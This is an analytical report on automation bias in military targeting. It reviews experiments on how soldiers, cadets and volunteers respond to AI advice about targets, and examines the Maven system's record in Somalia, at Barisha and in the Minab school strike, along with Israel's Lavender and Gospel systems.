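The aid did not slow the soldiers down, although Kogler had expected it to because interrogating a target took an average of 1.9 seconds. They fired at enemies after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 seconds without one, so they must have spent less time deciding when they had one. But targets stayed up for only three or four seconds, which left almost no time to look again after hearing the signal.

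Every soldier had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hurry from the effect of poor vision. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment also had a fixed but generous limit. To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers have to test the same people under different deadlines, with and without the same aid at each deadline.

The unaided rounds matter because a person who uses an aid sensibly can come to agree with it more often while becoming less accurate. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time with plenty of time and 65% of the time in a hurry, and an aid is right 80% of the time. With plenty of time, a person who judges independently will agree with the aid in 74% of cases. In a hurry, the best policy is always to follow the aid. Agreement then rises to 100% and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, which looks like automation bias. But without the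 aid, the hurried person would have been right only 65% of the time, so time pressure caused the loss of accuracy and the aid offset part of it.

In air defence, a wrong label can itself create time pressure, such as when software marks an aircraft as a missile. Experiments that set the deadline independently of the aid's advice do not capture this effect.

Canadian researchers varied another kind of pressure, the expectation of attack. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes the defence programme, in which 28 reservists patrolled a village in a modified video game and decided whether each figure they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. They read a briefing on a general threat before some sets of encounters.

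The warning in the briefing made participants more likely to report enemies but not significantly better at identifying the real ones. They also mistook somewhat more friends and neutrals for enemies, although the evidence for that increase was marginal. In signal detection terms, the warning lowered their threshold for reporting an enemy but did not significantly improve their sensitivity. The warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend may have affected the crew of the *Vincennes* in the same way.

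In another of the Canadian experiments, participants shot more friends when a friend might carry something that normally marked an enemy, especially if the item was conspicuous. When the enemies' appearance varied instead, participants shot fewer enemies but no more friends. The risk of shooting friends for this reason is a particular danger in coalitions, where an ally may carry unfamiliar equipment.

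### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, also working in the Canadian programme, studied how people use a rifle-mounted aid when they know how reliable it is. If friends and enemies are equally common and the aid recognizes 60% of friends, an "unknown" target is 2.5 times as likely to be an enemy as a friend. If the aid recognizes 90% of friends, the target is ten times as likely to be an enemy. A soldier with the better aid should therefore need less visual evidence before shooting an "unknown" target. To judge whether people relied on the aid appropriately, the researchers calculated the best threshold of evidence for each aid and compared it with the one people used. People who shot too readily at "unknown" targets were relying on the aid too much, and those who were too cautious were relying on it too little.

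Unlike Kahn and colleagues' scoring, this method accounts for the possibility that someone made the best possible use of the information and still shot a friend, as some of Kogler's soldiers probably did.

Participants were bad at working out the aid's reliability for themselves. They trusted an aid they believed was reliable and relied on an aid they trusted, but their beliefs were often wrong. According to Bryant, their trust and reliance became appropriate when the researchers told them the true figure. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' test, by contrast, seemed insensitive to reliability. The two tasks differed in too many ways to show that being told the figure explains the difference. The Canadian experiment is better evidence of the effect of being told, because it compared people who had the figure with people who did not.

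A second experiment varied how the aid was activated and how it gave its answer. These changes affected how much people said they trusted the aid, but generally not how much they relied on it. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for recording what people do, and crews may not use a prototype any better just because they say they like it.

The next step was to show the aid's reliability on the display, since a figure given in a briefing is easy to forget. The designers proposed a symbol that dims and breaks up as the aid becomes less reliable, and gauges that show reliability as a proportion. These work like graded alarms, which indicate how strong the evidence is instead of only sounding or staying silent. In a third experiment, the fading symbol made people better at telling friends from enemies. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined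 its answer and its reliability than when it showed them separately. An operator who has to look in two places may read the answer and miss the reliability.

Later Canadian work with an automatic target detector added information about the detector's bias, meaning how likely it was to detect a soldier rather than a civilian. In *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, Hollands told Motherboard that people informed of the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias. Identifying targets in line with the bias is useful if the bias suits the situation, but it puts more civilians in danger if the detector tends to mark civilians as soldiers.

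Another remedy is to have people decide for themselves before they see the aid's answer, so that it cannot influence their first judgment. Neither Kogler's soldiers nor the Illinois students had to do this, though the soldiers could study a target before pressing the switch. Kogler's soldiers would hardly have had time, because they fired after 3.3 seconds at targets that might vanish after three. Judging first is more practical for an analyst who has minutes than for a soldier or missile crew with only seconds.

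Stating an aid's reliability takes no extra time at the moment of firing, so it is the more promising remedy for such crews. But someone has to know the right figure. Kogler cites an estimate that the Army's rifle-mounted equipment was nearly 99% reliable, but points out that dead batteries, damage and allies without transponders would lower that in the field. A soldier told that the equipment was 99% reliable would then trust an "unknown" signal far too much, just as a crew unaware of an IFF fault can trust a missing reply too much.

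## Experiments on AI advice about targets

The soldiers who used Kogler's rifle aid knew how reliable it was, but a crew that receives AI software may know only that someone has tested it. In more recent experiments, people had to decide whether to accept an AI system's advice about a target without knowing how often the system was wrong.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

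Participants began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, with limits of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". In both cases, they chose at random whether the advice would be right, so it was wrong about half the time.

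Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was supposedly well tested, but more often for an AI when it was still in training. The table gives the estimated chance of switching after AI advice, by participants' background in AI.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
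|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiarity (news, friends, work)** | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| **Knowledge (two quiz questions)** | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| **Experience (programming, using AI)** | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| **All three combined** | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rise and fall to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, complete novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts come closest to the right level of trust.

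People with a middling background in AI were readier to take its advice, but that does not necessarily mean they trusted it too much, because the switching rates count changes to the right answer and to the wrong one alike. A separate analysis of participants who had done badly during practice is more informative. Among those with the least background in AI, only about half of the switches corrected a mistake, the share expected from guessing and then switching at random, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

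The high end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions completely right. The statistical model used a squared term, which allows the curve to bend only once, although the raw averages also rose and then fell.

Less skilled participants also switched more often. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This is sensible, since people who are bad at a task have more to gain from advice. But the average practice score was only 53%, barely better than chance, so most participants had little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's.

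### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to determine the answer.

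| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| **Year of survey** | 2025 | 2022 |
| **Correct answers in practice** | 77% | 52% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice** | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of trials in which it was wrong** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice** | 44.4% | 45.1% |

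The two pairs of figures for wrong advice differ because they use different sets of trials. The totals of 516 and 1,592 match the numbers of easier trials with any AI advice. In about half of those trials the advice was correct, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Excluding the trials with correct advice roughly doubles the rates, to about 8% and 18%.

The adjusted estimates come from a regression on 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. The regression controls for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

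These estimates understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because wrong advice sometimes matched a participant's own mistake, so there was no correct answer to give up. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice would have contradicted a correct answer in about 200 of the cadets' trials and 410 of the public's. The cadets would then have given up their correct answer in about 10% of those trials and the public in about 35%.

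The figures of about 45% for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret because everyone who did not switch apparently counted as rejecting it, including people who had already given the recommended answer. Under the same assumption about first answers, the cadets had already agreed with about 200 of roughly 258 correct recommendations. They kept their answer in 229 cases, so they actually rejected only about 30 of the roughly 60 correct recommendations they had disagreed with. The public would have rejected about 300 out of 380.

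These are rough estimates, but they show that two nearly identical percentages could hide a large difference. Kahn and colleagues treat the similarity as evidence against their prediction that cadets would show less algorithm aversion. Without the first answers, the published figures cannot confirm or refute that prediction.

### Does military training reduce automation bias?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education made them better at judging when to trust an AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and decision-making, and its academic theme in 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". But the study did not randomly assign people to West Point, and the two groups differed in other ways.

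The public was surveyed in 2022 and the West Point cadets in 2025, so differences between their results may partly reflect the year. Many people used AI chatbots for the first time in those three years and saw them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and most of the public still know little about AI. However, the test measures people's willingness to accept an AI's advice as well as their ability to identify aircraft, and that willingness may have changed. In 2025 more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas in 2022 clearly more of the public agreed than disagreed. Surveying the public again in 2025 would have separated the effect of West Point from the effect of the year.

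Skill could also explain the gap. A cadet who got 77% right in practice had good reason to keep an answer, while a member of the public who got 52% right was almost guessing. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score from five rounds is a crude measure, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill. The cadets were also all volunteers from a single American institution, and 72% were men, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male.

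Knowledge of AI is a weaker explanation for the gap than it might seem. In the regression, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The nine-country curve also doesn't clearly place the cadets past the point where switching peaks. Switching peaks at about 0.2 on the combined index in the raw averages, but at about 0.42 according to the published coefficients of the fitted curve. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, which is well past the first peak and almost exactly at the second.

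The cadets did switch nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the matched public. Relying on such a description helps if it is true, but in the experiment the adviser was wrong just as often whatever the description. Officers who do so would be more easily misled by a false assurance about their equipment, such as the *Gettysburg* crew's belief that IFF was working.

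Military training also varies in what it teaches. Before 2003, the Army trained its Patriot crews to trust the system and act quickly, which probably increased automation bias. To find out which training helps, researchers could randomly assign cadets to take a course on AI errors before or after the test.

The West Point test could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Measuring them would require an aid that marks only some aircraft, with participants free to investigate the unmarked ones too. Cadets who resist bad advice might still fail to look for an aircraft that the system had missed.

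### Deciding whether to kill on random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to label targets, as in the aircraft task, and also to decide whether to fire. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 American university students, then repeated it online with 423 adults in the United States.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to launch a missile. To make participants take the choice seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and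 of the damage from a drone strike.

The robot told participants that it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact, it did not analyse the images, and it disagreed with participants in half the trials regardless of whether they were right.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of first answers** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Changed their identification when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
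| **Final decision to fire or withdraw went against their first identification when the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| **Accuracy of final answers when the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. The accuracy losses of 18 and 24 percentage points therefore apply to only half the trials. Across all 12 trials, the advice lowered accuracy by about 9 points for the students and about 12 for the online participants.

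The robot's appearance made little difference. Some students faced a life-size robot and others saw it projected on a screen, with the same results. Online, participants changed their identification 67.9% of the time when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through displayed text. Participants' confidence in their first answer mattered more. Students who changed their answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who kept theirs. Both the students and the online participants were less likely to change their answer when they had first identified the people on the ground as civilians, which suggests some reluctance to kill on the robot's advice.

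Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI too much. The advice made participants less accurate, but they could hardly have known that it was random, because they never learned which answers were correct. A robot that was right 80% of the time would still have disagreed with a typical student in four or five trials out of 12, instead of the actual six, and nobody could reliably notice that difference. A student who is right 72% of the time should defer to an adviser that is right 80% of the time. The participants' mistake was to assume that an untested robot was that good. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

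The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they do not show that people trusted the robot because it was a machine. They might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger.

The reversal rates look far higher than the 8.3% and 18.2% from the aircraft task, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the adviser disagreed. The rough estimates of 10% for cadets and 35% for the public are a fairer comparison, though they cover only wrong advice. The remaining difference may come from how easily people could check the answer. Participants could see the features that determined the answer in the easier aircraft rounds, but in the drone task the symbol was gone and they had only a faint memory of it to compare with the robot's opinion.

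### What officers say and what people do

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of an imaginary AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. Nine features varied at random between descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision, independence from human control, and the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved. The officers rated their trust in each version on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to 0 to 1.

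Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust in the technology, which averaged 0.47 when it killed the most civilians. Trust averaged 0.70 at the highest level of precision and 0.59 at the lowest. It averaged 0.68 when a person and the machine shared control, compared with 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted the technology more if it was subject to international regulation, but whether adversaries were using it too made no clear difference.

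These officers were much closer to real commanders than students are, but they did not use any software or judge any targets. Unlike an officer deciding whether to fire, they also knew how many people the technology would kill. One wrote that strike systems without human control should have "precision above 95 percent accuracy". As the cargo scanner example showed, most of a detector's alarms can be false when targets are rare, even if its false alarm rate is 5%.

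Officers' stated trust may also poorly predict what they would do. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. An officer might do so under orders or because the alternative seems worse.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* measured both trust and behaviour in participants who searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. Their trust in the software fell as they grew tired or used it for longer, but fatigue did not change how much they used it. The software did not improve their detection when they were alert. Fatigue also made them more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying for crews on night watches.

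Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months in command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. When the assistant advised them to minimize total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Cadets explained their choices by citing the likely outcomes, the duty to protect people, their own values and trust in their teammate. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice did so again.

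The dilemma had no correct answer, so a changed choice was not evidence of automation bias. The groups were also small enough that the true difference between robot and human could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into the West Point survey, because cadets who are sceptical of AI in a questionnaire may be easier to persuade when they cannot check the answer.

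Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from a decision support system, especially when many civilians might die. Giving participants more detail removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias and warned against relying on a single study.

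People who prefer a human source can still show automation bias, since they can trust both sources too much. It is unclear whether the extra detail improved anyone's judgment. If it only made the software's recommendations more persuasive, people could have approved more bad strikes as well as more good ones. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes similar findings that trust in military AI varies with people's predispositions, the stakes they perceive and the information on the screen. These findings may come from the same research, so they are not necessarily independent evidence. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a detailed replica of a military targeting decision support system, a more realistic approach than a written survey.

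### From volunteers to crews in danger

Students and online volunteers differ from a missile crew in skill, and medical research gives some idea of how much skill matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among radiography students, compared with 4.8 among participants overall.

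Experiments on novices may therefore exaggerate how often skilled operators would accept wrong advice. However, the radiologists were experienced in the task itself. West Point cadets had military training but were new to identifying these aircraft. A missile crew may also have little practice with the unusual cases that its software gets wrong.

Other features of the experiments probably make automation bias look smaller than it would be in service. In the aircraft and drone tasks, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but a missile crew usually sees the software's label first. The advisers were also new to the participants, while a crew may have watched its system work correctly for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

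The effect of danger is harder to predict. Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task was not especially stressful, and their participants had no reason to fear for their lives. Participants who were unsure deferred more to the robot, so noise, fatigue and fear might make a crew defer more by making it less sure. But danger can also make people certain of something false, as it seems to have done on the *Vincennes*.

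Differences between conditions within an experiment are more likely to apply to crews than the exact percentages are. In a control room, too, people probably defer more when they are uncertain and depend more on the machine when they cannot check the answer. But the students' reversal rate of 58% is a poor basis for estimating how many false alarms a crew would approve, because it comes from people trying to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second.

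## What is known of AI-assisted targeting in war

The public evidence on how trained staff handle AI advice in a real war consists of descriptions of the software, a few old accuracy figures, counts of civilian deaths, and accounts of individual strikes, mostly from anonymous officials.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, a decision support system, which gathers data and recommends targets or actions but formally leaves the decision to a person.

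Object-detection software trained on drone and satellite imagery first marks vehicles and other objects in new images. Maven then combines these detections with radar signals, electronic communications and other reports in a single view. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that one display now replaces eight or nine systems.

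In the next step, target nomination, Maven can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. For each target, it can suggest a weapon, the friendly unit best placed to strike and a direction of attack. A commander selects the target and the means of attacking it by clicking on a screen. After the strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

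People are supposed to check every target before a strike, whether software or an analyst proposed it. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, staff nominate the target, legal advisers review it, and a commander approves it. The commander is usually a three-star officer, or someone more senior for sensitive targets. The published accounts do not report how long these people spend on each target, or whether they look at anything besides Maven's display. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

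Maven handles both deliberate targets and targets that are moving or previously unknown. Analysts choose deliberate targets, such as a naval base, in advance from lists that may go back decades, and for these Maven depends heavily on records that people made earlier. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military's AI is mostly designed to find moving or previously unknown targets. Since late 2024, Maven has also included a large language model, at first Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarize documents.

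About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 did by September, a Pentagon official said at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many of these users presumably never choose a target. Stanley said at the same event that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, an average of one every four minutes.

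### Old accuracy figures

The best-known figures for Maven's object detection come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which puts the first models' accuracy below 30% on new terrain in uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

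These figures are old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since they were produced. No recent figures for Maven appear to be public.

A single accuracy figure would have been hard to use even in 2024. A detector that is "60% accurate" might miss 40% of tanks but never mistake anything else for one, or it might find every tank but be wrong about 40% of the objects it labels as tanks. Separate scores for software and analysts also don't show how well analysts do after seeing the software's answer.

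### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia was one of the first places where US forces used Maven. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which takes the date from Manson's book, the software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi wrote the article for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. The table gives Airwars' counts for the two years on either side of that date, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike calculated from those counts.

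| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 |
| **Civilians killed, at least** | 25 | 79 |
| **Minimum deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| **Strikes with reported civilian casualties** | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, but this part is uncertain. If civilians were harmed in 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones, chance alone could easily produce the difference.

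Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets, but the rules for strikes had also changed. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this requirement, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors.

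The timing makes it even harder to separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules. US strikes had already surged in April 2017, eight months before the software arrived, so the "before" period includes months under those rules. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so it is unclear how many of the 153 later strikes Maven contributed to. If it contributed to only 10, it can explain little of the increase.

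Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But these figures could not have shown a reduction in harm even if there had been one. For example, if looser rules would have caused 100 deaths and better detection had prevented 21 of them, Airwars would still have counted 79 deaths.

The counts also change as researchers learn more. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had found at least 71 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command had admitted to two. Airwars' minimum for just the four years in the table is now 104. If researchers have examined the later strikes more closely than the earlier ones, that could explain part of the increase.

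Official figures are no substitute at present. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's role in one strike is publicly known. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, again drawing on Manson, writes that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

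Shabibi identifies the vehicle as one carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press, about 300 metres from the raid. Two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were killed. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding whose it was. Nothing public indicates that Maven's output addressed that question. The commander may have reasoned that anyone driving near a raid at night was probably coming to fight. In that case, his error was overestimating the base rate of hostile drivers in such situations, rather than trusting the software too much.

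Better detection still contributed to the outcome, because without it the commander would have had no vehicle to decide about. A system that finds more objects forces people to make more decisions, so the number of mistakes will rise even if people are no more likely to get each decision wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the death toll between 157 and 168.

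Strong evidence points to American responsibility, which President Trump has repeatedly questioned. Eight munitions experts told the Washington Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The United States has these missiles, but Iran and Israel do not. The US military's own investigation preliminarily found in March that the United States was responsible, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

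The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. The table combines journalists' and officials' reports about the site, including details from The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

| Year | Evidence about the building |
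|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show it inside the same compound as the base |
| 2015–16 | A wall and separate entrances appear |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Commercial images show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | An American analyst records the changes |
| 2026 | The US target database still lists a military site |

The analyst's note did not reach the people choosing targets. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst had entered it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record. A former official told the Associated Press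 that the Pentagon's separate list of places it must not attack, such as schools and hospitals, was also out of date.

The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the wall, the entrances and the play area had appeared. The images may therefore have shown signs of a school, which would mean that reviewers accepted the written label without looking closely at the images.

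### Warnings and missing findings

Some commanders may have known that the records were unreliable. CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Cohen's follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

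There is also an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. US Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone used this procedure for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The official findings could settle much of this. An investigating officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command's head said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the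 report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

CNN's sources said that Central Command had also not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Until the Pentagon publishes the report, the public account depends on anonymous officials, who disagree about the role of AI but agree that the data were old, a claim the satellite images support.

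### The dispute over AI's role

In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had built the target lists over many years, and argued that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images or searching the internet, where the school was easy to find.

The Washington Post's sources described a larger role for the software in the campaign. They said Maven had suggested targets, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, but they did not know whether it had suggested the school. A former defence official thought the building had probably been on a list already.

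In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had found that excessive trust in AI was one cause, along with faulty intelligence and old images, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026). According to CCTV's summary, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

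These accounts are compatible if Maven passed on an old record without misclassifying anything. Staff who assumed the record was current because Maven had not flagged it would have made an error of omission. This would be automation bias even if Maven could not flag old records, because staff would have been relying on a check that nobody was making. Their mistake would resemble the *Gettysburg* operators' belief that IFF was working.

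CNN's report describes commanders who saw a correct warning and accepted the risk, which is a different failure from trusting the software too much. A more accurate system would not have stopped them. The two failures could have happened together if commanders dismissed a general warning about old records and staff below them assumed that Maven would catch any specific problem.

A warning that a record is old is weak evidence that any one building is no longer a military site. If thousands of records carry the same warning, most of them probably still describe real military sites, and a commander may come to treat the warning as a nuisance. The warning is useful only if someone then checks a recent picture of the building.

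### Stale records and classifier errors

A classifier error occurs when software mislabels what a sensor has just recorded, for example by marking a bus as a missile launcher. Engineers can measure how often this happens by testing the software on images whose contents they know. They can then improve the software or change its threshold.

A stale record was correct when created but became wrong when the site changed. Testing the classifier would not reveal the problem, and even a perfect classifier would not solve it unless someone ran it on a new image and compared the result with the record. The risk grows with the age of the record. If 1% of listed sites changed use each year, about 96 of the original labels in a list of 1,000 would be wrong after ten years. Some of those sites may now be schools or other places with civilians in them.

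Agreement between the target list, the map and the coordinates is weak evidence that the building was identified correctly if all three relied on the same record for its identity. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Washington Post that the biggest challenge was supplying the software with current and accurate data.

Speed can make both mistaken detections and outdated records more dangerous. If Maven proposes targets faster than staff can check them, each detection and each old record gets less attention. A quicker strike can help when the target is moving, because its position goes out of date within minutes and the situation has less time to change. Speed doesn't help when an old record fails to show that a building has been a school, behind its own wall, for ten years. A pause to take a new picture could save the school.

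The attackers may have had time to pause and recheck the target at Minab. According to The Decoder, Maven with Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If checking each one against a recent image takes half an hour, 50 analysts could check 1,000 in ten hours. Both the half hour and the number of analysts are assumptions, but planning had begun well before the first strike. The attackers also chose when to start the war, whereas a Patriot crew has a minute or less to respond to an incoming object.

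Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could also do some of the rechecking by comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging doubtful sites for a person to examine. This would produce its own false alarms, since a map may be wrong or an enemy may label a depot as a school. Staff would need time to resolve them, and the campaign's pace seems to have left too little.

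### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed claims about errors in AI-assisted targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. The Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, described two systems. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Before the war, Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that such a system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza in 2021. The military had previously produced 50 a year there.

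In April 2024, +972 published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. Intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% of the labels were correct. The army then allowed wide use of the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

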